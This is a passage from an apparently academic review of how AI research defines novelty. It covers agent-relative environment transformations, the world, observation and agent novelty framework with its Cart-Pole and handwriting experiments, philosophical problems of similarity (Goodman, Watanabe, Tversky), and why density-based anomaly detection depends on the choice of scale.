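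A better reply starts with Langley's point that open-world learning need not be entirely unconstrained. He is writing about learners, which must restrict the models they consider if they are to adapt from little experience. Testers are restricted too, since they can only present changes that somebody can specify and build. A change from a finite list can still surprise an agent if neither the agent nor its designers have seen the list. If the designers had the list, they could train the agent on samples from it until the test held few surprises. So whether a list of changes amounts to a closed world seems to depend on whether the agent or its designers have seen it.

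Boult and colleagues' objection partly applies to their own account. In their treatment of Cart-Pole, they describe the state of the world as a list of quantities, such as gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole, and their functions compare these lists. If a second cart appeared, someone would have to extend the list before the functions could compare states that include it.

They also concede that a constructive model, one that generates its novelties, can be consistent with their definition, although they don't require one. A tester could produce changes from a catalogue of transformations and then use their functions to judge whether each result is novel for a given agent. The objection is a good reason not to *define* novelty by a catalogue, but testers can still use one as a source of test cases.

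### Changes that are new only to some agents

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for building test environments on a grid, using a version of the pogo-stick task. It takes a middle position because it also defines novelty relative to the agent, but defines a transformation without reference to one. A transformation is a function *v*: *E* → *E*′ from one environment to another, which may change the layout, the objects and inhabitants, the crafting recipes, the available actions, or the effects or costs of those actions. Testers can combine several such changes. A transformation "may introduce *novelties* for some agents", depending on what they know, what they perceive and how they represent it.

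One example is a transformation that flips the layout. Suppose the grid has six columns and the crafting table is in column 1. A left-to-right flip moves the table to column 6. An agent that assumes the old layout walks to column 1 and finds no table, so the flip is a novelty for it. Another agent has a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to objects around it, and heads for the table wherever the sensor detects it. Because this agent doesn't need a stored position, it may reach the table as easily as before.

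Goel, Wei and colleagues say only that the second agent *may not* encounter novelty, and they are right to be cautious, because a mirror flip exchanges left and right. If the sensor used to show a wall one cell to the left and a tree four cells to the right, it now shows the tree on the left and the wall on the right. An agent that learned in a single fixed layout may never have had those readings, and it may have learned to turn left after the door. If the tester had instead rotated the whole room by half a turn, including the agent, every distance reading would be the same and the agent could not detect the change from its sensor. Almost every object would be in a different cell of the grid, however, so the agent that relies on stored positions would still be lost.

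Those who place novelty in the world lose little by speaking this way. Molineaux and colleagues already use "environment transformation" as their main term, and remark that people sometimes call such transformations novelties. A tester who adopts NovelGym's usage can still present two agents with the same transformation, but has to check separately whether it is a novelty for each.

An agent can also meet a novelty when nobody has transformed its environment. For example, a chess program can face a rare but legal capture for the first time. A tester could produce the capture with a T-transformation that starts each game one move before it, but an opponent could also play it in an unaltered game.

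## Novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent's response

Boult and colleagues designed their framework to cover deliberate changes as well as cases like the rare capture, in which nobody has changed the game. They open with three questions that existing definitions don't clearly answer. Is a noticeable change a novelty if it doesn't affect how well an agent does its task? Is a change a novelty if it harms performance but the agent can't directly perceive it? And if the world has stayed the same but a random sensing error produces a strange input, is that novel?

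They deal with these questions by judging separately whether a situation is new as a state of the world, new as an observation, and new according to the agent's own response. Any combination of the three is possible. They speak of *theories* of novelty in the plural because their framework is a list of parts to fill in, and each way of filling them in for a task gives a different theory of what is novel in that task.

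### The parts of the framework

The worked example is Cart-Pole, the problem from the previous section in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The *world state* is a list of numbers that describes whatever matters to the task at one moment. In Cart-Pole it has sixteen entries:

| Quantity | Ordinary value | Does the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 | No |
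| Mass of the cart | 1.0 | No |
| Mass of the pole per unit of length | 0.1 | No |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 | No |
| Force of a push | 10 | No |
| Sideways force on the cart | 0 | No |
| Lowest and highest allowed cart position | −2.4 and 2.4 | No |
| Lowest and highest allowed pole angle | −12° and 12° | No |
| Time between updates | 0.02 seconds | No |
| Start time | 0 | No |
| Cart position, cart velocity, pole angle, pole angular velocity | Random at the start, between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes, all four |

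The *perceptual operator* is the function that turns a world state into an *observation*, which is the agent's only access to the world. In Cart-Pole it drops twelve of the numbers in the world state and passes on the other four. In a robot it would include the camera and any processing of the picture before the agent receives it, because all of that is external to the agent in this framework.

The agent has an *internal state*. A *state recognition function* takes the current observation and internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action. A designer may reserve some internal states for when the agent concludes that something is novel. The framework calls the set of these states N. If N is empty, the agent has no way to register novelty. An image classifier doesn't act in the usual sense, so the label it reports counts as its action. The action leads to the next world state,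 although the world may also change in ways that nobody assumed.

The *experience record*, which Boult and colleagues call the experience tensor, lists every world state the agent has been in, whether or not the agent remembers it.

The *dissimilarity function* D_w compares two world states in full, and D_o compares the observations that the perceptual operator produces from them. Both functions are non-negative and depend on the task, so two states that differ only in ways irrelevant to it can have a dissimilarity of zero. They need not be distances in the mathematical sense, because they can be asymmetric, as human judgements of similarity can be. A state counts as novel when its dissimilarity exceeds the function's threshold, δ_w or δ_o.

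*Regret* measures how much worse an action turns out than the best available one, and it also comes in three versions. World regret uses the full world state, so only an *oracle*, a judge that knows the true state, can compute it. Observation regret compares an action with the best choice available given only the observations. Agent regret is specific to one agent, and it may exceed observation regret if that agent uses its observations badly. An agent can estimate its own regret, but the estimate may be wrong, because the best decision on limited information can still end badly.

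### The three definitions

Suppose an agent α is in world state w′ at time t, and Eₜ₋₁ is its experience record up to the moment before. The state is a **world novelty** for α at time t if

min over w in Eₜ₋₁ of D_w(w, w′; Eₜ₋₁) > δ_w

The present state is a world novelty if it differs from every recorded state by more than the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the record holds three states whose dissimilarities from the present one are 5, 3 and 0.4, the present state is familiar because 0.4 is below 1.

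The record has to stop at t−1. In the preprint, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the formula's record runs to time t. Read literally, it includes the state being judged, which never differs from itself, so the minimum difference would always be zero and nothing could be novel. The conference version avoids this problem.

The record is also an optional input to the dissimilarity function, which lets the function account for how often things occur. If bicycles used to be one in a hundred vehicles on an agent's roads and are now half of them, that can be a world novelty even though every object is of a familiar kind.

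The state is an **observation novelty** for α at time t if

min over w in Eₜ₋₁ of D_o(w, w′; Eₜ₋₁) > δ_o

The procedure is the same, but it compares the agent's sensor readings of the states. The perceptual operator may change over time, so an unchanged scene can become an observation novelty. The paper's example is a transmission glitch that introduces errors into the image of a static scene the agent has seen before.

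An observation x is an **agent novelty** for α at time t if

fₜ(x) = N

where fₜ is the state recognition function. N is a set of states, so the condition is better read as "the state that results belongs to N". In words, the agent either fails to match the observation to any of its internal states or enters a state reserved for novel inputs. The condition involves no record and no dissimilarity function, only what the agent does with the input.

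An input that the agent matches to the wrong state is not an agent novelty. When a patient mistakes a mass spectrometer for a printer, for example, the machine is not an agent novelty, but it is still novel *for* him in the sense of Muhammad and colleagues. An input can also be an agent novelty without being novel for the agent, as when an over-sensitive program raises an alarm at a picture it has seen many times and still has in memory.

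### Relative to experience but not to memory

World novelty is defined for a particular agent at a particular time, using that agent's own record. If two chess programs face the same position on the same day and only one has met a similar position before, the position is a world novelty only for the other. A day later it may not be a world novelty for either. The word "world" is there because the oracle compares whole world states rather than observations. People who dispute whether novelty lies in the world often overlook this dependence on the agent, and the label probably doesn't help, because it sounds like the name for something that exists whether or not any agent does.

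World novelty depends on what has happened to the agent but on nothing else about the agent, so it differs from the knowledge view in three kinds of case.

If novelty is relative to what an agent knows, a familiar thing becomes novel again when the agent forgets it. Under the framework, a thing is a world novelty only the first time the agent meets it, because the record still includes it after the agent forgets.

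On the knowledge view, which a later section examines, a situation is not novel for an agent that could have worked it out beforehand. Under the framework, such a situation is still a world novelty when it first occurs, if it is unlike everything in the record.

In the remaining case, an observation novelty is not a world novelty. This can happen because the record holds complete world states, including features the agent could not sense. Suppose a robot works for a year in a room with an ultraviolet lamp that its camera can't detect, and then receives a camera that can. The lamp has been in the record all along, so it is not a world novelty, but it is an observation novelty because the room now looks unlike anything the robot has observed. The framework calls this combination *faux* novelty, which seems a poor name, since the robot is seeing the lamp for the first time.

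The preprint and the conference version of the paper treat the new camera differently. In the preprint, the perceptual operator is a function that may change over time. In the conference version, the world state includes the settings of the sensing hardware, so a tester could choose a function D_w that counts the new camera as a change in the world, which would make the same event a world novelty.

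In all these cases the agent can't verify the novelty. Only an oracle that has the record and D_w can determine that a state is a world novelty. An agent seldom stores all its inputs, and it doesn't have the true D_o. It has to learn an approximation from data or rely on rules that its programmers wrote.

### Whether the "property of objects" charge applies

Goel and colleagues cite the 2019 survey by Boult et al. when they object to treating novelty as a property of objects, as does Goel in his doctoral paper. Four of the survey's six authors later co-wrote the conference version of the framework, which raises the question of whether the objection also applies to the framework.

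World novelty is relative to an agent and a time, unlike a property such as mass, which an object has regardless of who is looking. Muhammad and colleagues remark that things in the world do not come labelled "novel", and the framework does not require such labels.

There is a real disagreement behind the charge, though. Both sides treat novelty as a relation, but they differ over which features of the agent belong in it. For the Tufts group, novelty depends on what an agent remembers and can infer. The framework accounts for cognition only in agent novelty, which is defined by the agent's reaction, not by whether it had the knowledge to do better. So none of the framework's three definitions defines novelty as what the agent doesn't know.

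### How the three judgements combine

Three yes-or-no judgements can combine in eight ways. Boult and colleagues name the combinations as follows. The cases are partly theirs.

| World novelty? | Observation novelty? | Agent novelty? | Name | A case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | A steady sideways force starts to act on the cart, and the agent flags the odd motion |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | The same force starts, and the agent has no way to register novelty |
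| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | A hidden second pole gets longer, and the agent happens to raise a false alarm at that moment |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | The hidden pole gets longer, and the agent carries on |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A glitch distorts the picture of a familiar scene, and the agent flags it |
| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | The same glitch occurs, and the agent reads the scene as usual |
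| No | No | Yes | Faux | The agent flags an ordinary picture of a familiar scene |
| No | No | No | No novelty | Nothing has changed, and the agent carries on |

In the third row the agent is right by luck, because it cannot react directly to a change that leaves no trace in its observations. A tester who checks only whether an alarm followed the change would still give the agent credit.

Two further terms depend on regret. A world novelty is *managed* if it makes almost no difference to the agent's regret. The experiments below show that a moderate change in gravity is managed in Cart-Pole. A novelty is a *nuisance* if world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Boult and colleagues imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. Someone who could see the pendulum might steer the cart away from it, but even the best agent that observes only the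 four quantities might have no reason to. The agent's push can then have high world regret and no observation regret.

Boult and colleagues advise testers to avoid managed and nuisance novelties, or at least to allow for them in scoring. Otherwise, in the pendulum case, a score based on world regret would penalise the agent for missing something it could not see.

Researchers do not yet use these names consistently. Boult and colleagues' framework defines a managed novelty as a kind of world novelty, but its table also lists "managed faux" novelties, which are not world novelties. Goel and colleagues use "nuisance" in a different sense, for a novelty that neither contributes to a task nor obstructs it, such as a newcomer with nothing useful to offer an agent that crafts pogo sticks. Their sense is close to what Boult and colleagues call managed, so a reader of both papers could easily misread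 a result.

### Changing gravity, the push and the sideways force

To apply the definitions to Cart-Pole, Boult and colleagues needed a dissimilarity function. They rejected the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers because it depends on the units of measurement, treats every quantity as equally important to the task, and would count two runs of the same Cart-Pole world as different merely because the pole started at a different angle.

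They instead compare two worlds by what happens next in each. The calculation goes like this:

1. Take an agent that plays optimally in the first world, w, and let it play in the second world, w̌.
2. At each step, note the four observed quantities, x̌, and the action the agent chooses, a*.
3. Set both worlds to those same observed quantities, and leave the hidden ones, such as gravity, as they are in each world.
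4. Apply the action a* in both worlds and take the next observation from each.
5. Square the difference between the two observations, and average over all the steps and starting positions.

As a formula, with P for the perceptual operator, T for the function that gives the next world state, and M(w, x̌) for world w with its observed quantities set to x̌:

D_o(w, w̌) = average of [P(T(M(w, x̌), a*)) − P(T(M(w̌, x̌), a*))]²

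In a simplified example that ignores the pole, if the agent pushes a cart of mass 1 to the right with a force of 10 for 0.02 seconds, the cart's velocity rises by 0.2. If a sideways force of 2 also acts in the same direction, the velocity rises by 0.24. The velocities differ by 0.04, which adds 0.0016 to the squared difference for that step.

The result is the average squared error that an expert from the first world would make when predicting the second. Any two states of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero, as they should. The measure is asymmetric because the expert comes only from the first world. It also depends on which expert the oracle uses, and an arbitrary reference agent is allowed where no optimal agent is available. The next section discusses whether a measure could do without any agent.

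The world version, D_w, works the same way but leaves out the perceptual operator. Read literally, it compares complete next states, which include gravity and the masses, so the choice of units matters again.

The experiments used a simple near-optimal agent. At each step it simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, and picks whichever leaves the pole closer to upright. It gives a little weight to how fast the pole is turning and none to where the cart is. The simulation uses fixed values for gravity, the masses, the pole's length, the push and the sideways force. The agent is *non-adaptive*, meaning it never revises these values, even if all its predictions are wrong.

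The researchers varied the force of the push and the sideways force, and averaged over 20 starting states for each setting. In both cases dissimilarity grew as the true value moved away from the value the agent assumed. By this measure, a change to either force is an observation novelty once it is large enough for the dissimilarity to pass the threshold. The agent observes neither force, but a hidden quantity can be detected through its effect on how observed quantities change from one moment to the next.

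The effects on performance were quite different:

| Change | Effect on the non-adaptive agent |
|---|---|
| Gravity or length of the pole, within reasonable limits | None, although its simulations used the old value |
| Force of the push, within reasonable limits | None |
| Push too weak to counter gravity | The pole falls |
| Push so strong that it tips the pole past the limit at once | The agent fails immediately |
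| Sideways force different from the assumed value | Performance falls further as the difference grows |
| Sideways force greater than 10, the force of a push | The pole falls whatever the agent does |

Boult and colleagues call the results for gravity and the push surprising. The likely explanation is that this agent only has to choose between left and right. If the pole leans to the right, a push to the right is usually better whether it is strong or weak, so an agent that misjudges its strength still picks the correct side. A sideways force can change which side is correct. For example, a strong enough wind towards the right may make pushing left the better move in a position where the agent expects to push right.

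This is evidence that a change can be large by a sensible measure of dissimilarity and still not affect performance. But the task was very forgiving. An agent that could vary how hard it pushed would presumably perform worse if it misjudged its own strength.

Boult and colleagues distinguish harmless novelties from damaging ones by the regret of the agent from the unchanged world when it acts in the changed one. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action, where the loss is 1 if the pole or the cart goes out of bounds and 0 otherwise. (The paper uses the symbol a* for both actions, but treating them as the same action would always make the regret zero.) They conclude that a novelty with zero regret does not affect performance and that a near-optimal agent can ignore it.

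That conclusion fails for the strongest sideways forces. If the wind is stronger than any push, even the best action loses, so regret is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a harmless change. Zero regret means that the agent could not have done better, so a tester who wants to know whether a novelty did damage has to look at performance as well.

They also describe a Cart-Pole world with a second cart and pole that the agent can't observe and that never touch the first. If the hidden pole changes, D_w is above zero but D_o is exactly zero, because the observations stay the same. If the change is large enough, this is an imperceptible world novelty. The novelty is also managed, because regret doesn't depend on the hidden pole.

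If the testers change only the task, so that the agent also has to report novelties, the hidden pole becomes a nuisance. World regret then depends on whether the agent reports the novelty, but observation regret does not, because nothing in the observations could have prompted a report.

### Handwriting

In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) applied the framework to a practical problem. Two of them, Derek Prijatelj and Walter Scheirer, had also worked on the framework. The agent in the paper receives images of handwritten lines and must transcribe the text, identify the writer, and identify the overall appearance of the page, such as whether it is a clean scan or looks antique.

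When the framework is applied to handwriting recognition, the world consists of handwritten pages, and the perceptual operator is a camera, possibly with some processing that extracts features from the image. The experience record is the training set, together with what the agent learns indirectly from the validation data used to tune it. Human-made labels take the place of the oracle. World regret is the agent's error measured against those labels, such as the rate at which it misreads characters. Observation regret is whatever the agent's own model penalises.

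They also supply a case for most of the combined types:

- *Unanimous*: a new character or a new writer's style that is present on the page, visible in the image and flagged by the agent.
- *Imperceptible*: the microscopic composition of the paper, or the history of the document, which a human examiner could establish by other means.
- *Faux*: noise in the camera that makes a familiar page look new, or a plain error by the recognition model.
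- *Managed*: a change to another language that uses the same characters, which barely affects the transcription of characters.
- *Nuisance*: a stain or tear that the agent keeps mistaking for a letter.

They give no example of ignored novelty, but one would be an agent attributing a new writer's page to a known writer with similar handwriting.

Prijatelj and colleagues treat the agent's internal state as the label it predicts, so they equate agent novelty with observation novelty. They also say that an observation novelty differs from everything in the agent's "stored experience", whereas Boult and colleagues had insisted that the record of experience is external to the agent. These simplifications are reasonable for a classifier that keeps its training set, but they remove the distinction between what happened to an agent and what it retains.

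Their description of world novelty as "actual novelty that exists in an environment" also sounds much more like the view the Tufts group attacks than anything in the framework. But their account is still relative, because in transcription a world novelty is a character, word or phrase that has not appeared before in the world as sampled up to that point.

The experiments used IAM, a collection of English handwriting, and RIMES, a French one. For transcription, the agent had an extra category for novel characters. It got 94.9 per cent of characters right and correctly judged whether a line contained a novel character for 96.6 per cent of lines. The second figure partly measures how well the agent recognises a category it has already seen, because the training data included examples of the "novel" category, such as crossed-out words and some of the accented letters that French has and English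 lacks. If the training set is the experience record, an accented letter that occurred in it is not a world novelty when it appears again in the test.

In the page-appearance task, the agent trained on mirror-reversed and blurred pages as examples of novelty. Inverted colours appeared only in the test data, and vertically flipped pages appeared only in the validation and test data. The best version of the agent judged novelty correctly in 63.9 per cent of cases. The page-appearance and transcription tasks differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of having seen examples, but it suggests caution about the transcription score.

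A larger evaluation ran about 55,000 tests on altered versions of the English data. In each test the agent received familiar material at first, and then unknown writers, new pens or new backgrounds began to appear. Its accuracy at identifying the writer averaged 72.7 per cent without novelty and 22.0 per cent with it. The sideways force in Cart-Pole and the new material here both hurt performance, but the handwriting agent could not be a near-optimal player with one wrong number in its simulation, so its results are better evidence of how badly ordinary systems can fail.

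Prijatelj and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data are an imperfect oracle. The proportions of labels in a dataset may not match those in the world, and labels may be missing, which is common for new things. RIMES, for example, doesn't record who wrote its documents, so the researchers treated every document as the work of an unknown writer. In effect, whoever writes the labels decides which features of the world can be novel. If a dataset has no labels for pens, a new pen can't be marked as a world novelty.

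### One space in place of three

In *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) later described the framework's world, observations and agent with a single pattern, which consists of a space of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity on that space, and a sequence of observations recorded from it. A description of a world, a set of sensors and an agent uses one copy of the pattern for each, plus functions that link them. A simpler problem may need only two copies, one for the world and one for an agent with perfect sensors, and the paper concentrates on that case.

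Novelty then depends on whether an event belongs to X_t, the set of events known at time t. An *indicator function* returns 1 for an event x in X_t and 0 for one outside it, and x is novel if the result is 0. X_t may be the range of events that a learner's model covers or an evaluator's record of observations. Informally, novelty is "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time".

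This definition makes the choice of reference explicit. For world novelty, the known set contains the states close enough to something in the experience record. For agent novelty, it contains whatever the agent manages to place. The set can also include prior knowledge, which the 2021 framework kept out of world and observation novelty. The definition therefore allows both the history view and the knowledge view, and favours neither until someone specifies whose known set it uses.

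The formalism has a weak point in its dissimilarity measure. In the mathematics that Prijatelj and colleagues draw on, a measure assigns a size to a set of states, and the size of two separate sets together is the sum of their sizes. The dissimilarity functions of the earlier framework compare two states and need not add up this way. The Cart-Pole function, which depends on the order of the two worlds, doesn't seem to be a measure in this sense. The paper suggests using a threshold to convert a dissimilarity into a yes-or-no verdict, which is all the definition by membership needs. But the definitions still don't seem to fully support the claim that the formalism generalises all of the earlier framework.

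The new version adds an account of how much evidence it takes to establish that something is novel. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the process that produces its observations. Each observation may rule some of them out. If the learner rules out all of them, the true process must be one it had not considered, and it has detected a novelty.

The amount of evidence a learner needs to recognize a new sequence depends on the sequence. Suppose the only known sequences are 0010 and 0111, and the learner receives a new sequence one digit at a time. If the first digit is 1, it rules out both. If the sequence is 0011, the first digit fits both, the second rules out 0111, the third still fits 0010, and only the fourth shows that the sequence is new. To confirm that a sequence is *known*, the learner always has to read to the end. With random processes, the learner generally can't be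 certain, so it needs thresholds for how confident to be before it accepts a hypothesis or rejects them all.

Prijatelj and colleagues call hypotheses *observationally equivalent* if the observations can't verify or falsify any of them. For example, the hypothesis that a Cart-Pole world has a short hidden pole is observationally equivalent to the hypothesis that it has a long one. An agent may hold both hypotheses and know that they differ, but be unable to find out which is true, however much evidence it gathers.

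## How different a situation must be to count as new

World novelty and observation novelty both depend on a measure of how different two states are and a threshold that the difference must pass. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* leaves both to the task and its users. Both are needed because every situation differs from every earlier one in some respect, if only in its date. Unless the world itself determines the measure and threshold, a claim of novelty depends on how someone chose them as well as on the facts and the record.

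### Similar in what respect

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is almost uninformative unless we specify how they are similar.

If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else, because any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Ranking pairs by how many properties they share doesn't help, Goodman argues, because every pair shares the same number, for a reason given in the next subsection. That leaves weighing properties by importance, but he calls importance "highly volatile" because it changes with context and interest.

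In one of his examples, a spectator at an airport may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. In another, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The first two look alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are more alike.

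Goodman compares similarity with motion, which also means little until we say what a thing moves in relation to. Unlike "moves", though, the word "similar" becomes redundant once we say how two things are similar. If two bags are similar in that both weigh 20 kilograms, we can just say that both weigh 20 kilograms.

The concept of novelty holds up better than similarity when we specify the respect in which it applies. "This situation is new in that a sideways force acts on the cart" becomes "no earlier state in the record had a sideways force", which still compares the situation with a record. But every situation is new in some respect. A routine game of chess may be the first played on a particular table on a wet Tuesday, so a tester still has to say which firsts count as novel.

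Goodman holds that we need at least a partial theory of what an experiment tests before we can tell whether we have repeated it. Someone told to "do that again" after swatting a fly might ask whether to swat another fly or make the same movement. A tester who wants to know whether a robot has "been in this situation before" faces a similar question about what counts as the same situation.

### Why counting properties does not help

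Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that every pair of distinct objects shares the same number of properties, if we count all possible properties. People call this the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Suppose there are three ordinary ducklings, A, B and C, and an ugly duckling, D. Here we can identify a *predicate* with the set of ducklings it is true of. Each duckling is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that is true of none of them and one that is true of all four.

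If a predicate is true of both A and B, its set contains both. C may be in or out, and so may D, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 predicates: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. The same argument works for any two birds, so A and the ugly duckling, D, also share four: {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}.

| Number of birds the predicate is true of | How many such predicates | Shared by A and B | Shared by A and D |
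|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 4 |

With *n* objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates. (Goodman gives the total as 2ⁿ − 1, because he leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing.)

This is a problem for measuring novelty by counting differences. Of the 16 predicates, four are true of A but not B and four are true of B but not A, so any two birds differ on exactly eight. In general, any two distinct objects differ on half of all predicates. If the objects are states of the world, a threshold below half makes every state novel unless it exactly repeats an earlier one, and a threshold of half or more makes no state novel.

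Giving the predicates unequal weights breaks the tie. Suppose the predicate {A, B, C} is "has yellow down" and has a weight of 10, while every other predicate has a weight of 1. A and B now score 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13, while A and D still score 4. D, the ugly duckling, is now the odd one out, but only because we chose to give yellow down more weight.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups his theorem with a puzzle of Goodman's. Call something *grue* if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and wasn't. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. If the first emerald examined after the date is green, it is the first that isn't grue, and if it is blue, it is the first that isn't green. So which emerald breaks the pattern depends on the words used to record the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*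 (2014) describes the lesson as a need to tell which predicates we can project from past cases to new ones.

The theorem treats every set of birds as a property, including sets that no biologist would have a reason to mention. Someone who thinks that only some sets correspond to real properties can therefore accept the arithmetic and reject the conclusion that all birds are equally alike. The theorem still shows that logic alone doesn't determine which properties are real.

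### Whether human judgement can supply the measure

A tester might use people's judgements to measure how different two situations are, since people can agree that some things are more alike than others. However, these judgements may not behave like a distance, which is the same in both directions. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reports that people judge North Korea to be more similar to "Red China" than Red China is to North Korea, and an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse.

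Tversky explained this by comparing features instead of measuring distances. If A and B are the sets of features of objects *a* and *b*, then in his *contrast model*

S(*a*, *b*) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Similarity rises with shared features and falls with features that only one object has. In a comparison "*a* is like *b*", people may give more weight to features found only in *a*, the subject, so α is greater than β.

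Suppose two countries share two features, the lesser-known one has one feature of its own, and the better-known one has five. Every feature is equally prominent, and θ = 3, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The similarity of the lesser-known country to the better-known one is 6 − 1 − 2.5 = 2.5. The similarity of the better-known country to the lesser-known one is 6 − 5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Later experiments support this evidence less than its fame suggests. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) asked 84 students to rate the similarity of pairs of countries and animals on a scale from 1 to 9, with different students rating each direction. When the pairs came from one domain at a time, the averages for countries were 5.48 and 5.39 in the two directions, and those for animals were both 4.88. The five country pairs taken from Tversky showed no asymmetry either. A second experiment found asymmetries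 in some kinds of comparison but again not in rated similarity. Asymmetries appeared in the ratings only when the same people judged both directions. Aguilar and Medin conclude that the effect on ratings occurs only under quite narrow conditions.

If dissimilarity really is asymmetric, the order of events affects what is novel. An agent that has seen only circles might find an ellipse familiar, while one that has seen only ellipses might find a circle new, because the threshold for novelty can fall between the two dissimilarities. Even if dissimilarity is symmetric, Tversky's account makes it hard to derive a measure of it from people's judgments. He holds that people know a great deal about any object and select a few relevant features for the task at hand, so their judgments will change with the task. But this is a fact about people, and it doesn't show that there is no measure in the world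 independent of their judgments.

### Rare on one scale and ordinary on another

A statistical approach learns from past data how often different inputs occur and treats improbable ones as anomalies, so it doesn't need a list of properties. Researchers often use rarity as a stand-in for novelty, although a rare thing may have happened before.

For a quantity that varies continuously, the usual tool is a *probability density*, the probability per unit of length around a point. A program estimates the density from data and flags any input whose density is below a threshold. But some programs trained on one standard collection of photographs failed to flag pictures from a very different collection. Researchers often blamed such failures on errors in the estimated density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the method could fail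 even with the true density.

Suppose darts land evenly over a round board of radius 1, and let *x* be a dart's distance from the centre. The chance that a dart lands within distance *x* is the share of the board inside that circle, which is *x*². The density of *x* is the rate at which this chance grows, 2*x*. It is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9, so a dart near the centre looks rare and one near the edge looks common. A tester who flags the least dense 5 per cent of throws will flag every dart closer to the centre than about 0.22, including one at 0.1.

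A second tester records *y* = *x*², the share of the board that lies closer to the centre than the dart. To convert a density to a new scale, we divide it by the rate at which the new quantity changes with the old one:

density of *y* = 2*x* ÷ 2*x* = 1

The two darts are now at *y* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.81. Every dart has density 1, so no density threshold can separate these two. Yet the testers watched the same throws, and each could reconstruct the other's log by squaring its numbers or taking their square roots.

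Changing the scale does not change the probabilities. A dart has a 2 per cent chance of landing between *x* = 0.05 and *x* = 0.15, and the same chance of landing between the corresponding values, *y* = 0.0025 and *y* = 0.0225. But that band is 0.1 wide on the first scale and 0.02 wide on the second, so its density, which is probability divided by width, differs between the two scales.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, a change of scale can give every point almost any density we like. We choose the density *s*(*x*) we want each point to have, then define a new scale *z* that grows at the rate of the old density divided by *s*(*x*). With the darts, a density of 2 − *x* requires *z* to grow at the rate 2*x*/(2 − *x*). On that scale the dart at 0.1 has a density of 1.9 and the one at 0.9 has a density of 1.1, so the ranking has reversed.

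Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help either, at least in two or more dimensions. For any two points, Le Lan and Dinh construct a rearrangement of the space that leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the two points' densities. Knowing that the data follow a bell curve therefore doesn't determine which of the two is the outlier.

Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion depends on an explicit principle that, given unlimited data, the verdict on an input should not change when we describe the input in another way without losing information. They largely accept the practical objection that nobody rescales data to confuse a detector, but reply that the usual format of the data results from many earlier choices, such as how manufacturers tuned a camera's sensor and how someone shrank the images. Anyone who rejects the principle has to say which format is the right one, which is a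 decision about what matters.

One of the paper's illustrations is less convincing. It is a generated image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the proportion of white as 1001⁻³, but the densities it gives require 1001⁻¹.) Viewers notice the white pixels, whereas the density method flags only the grey ones. But the grey pixels really are rarer, so the example shows two reasonable senses of "unusual" disagreeing rather than a plain failure of the method.

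### Anomalous compared with what

Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density by a second density, called the *background*, which describes how anomalies would be distributed. A change of scale divides both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the background spreads anomalies evenly over distances from 0 to 1, its density is 1 on the first dart scale, and the ratio at *x* = 0.1 is 0.2. On the second scale, the background density at that point is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 5, again 0.2.

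However, if the background spreads anomalies evenly over the *board*, the ratio is 1 everywhere on both scales and no dart stands out. The ratio therefore does not depend on the scale, but it can be calculated only after someone has specified how anomalies would be distributed.

Another way to get a stable answer is to use the probability of landing in a region, which doesn't depend on the scale, but then someone has to divide the space into regions. The same problem arises with data that come in separate units, such as text, because someone has to decide what counts as one unit and which variants to treat as the same.

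This bears on whether *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of spotting inputs that did not come from the same source as the training data, is well defined. Le Lan and Dinh report a result from other researchers that no test can beat chance at telling a given source from an unspecified outlier source. For example, if a detector flags 5 per cent of normal inputs, an anomalous source that produces only inputs from the other 95 per cent will never trigger it. The task becomes well defined once someone specifies which outlier sources the detector has to catch.

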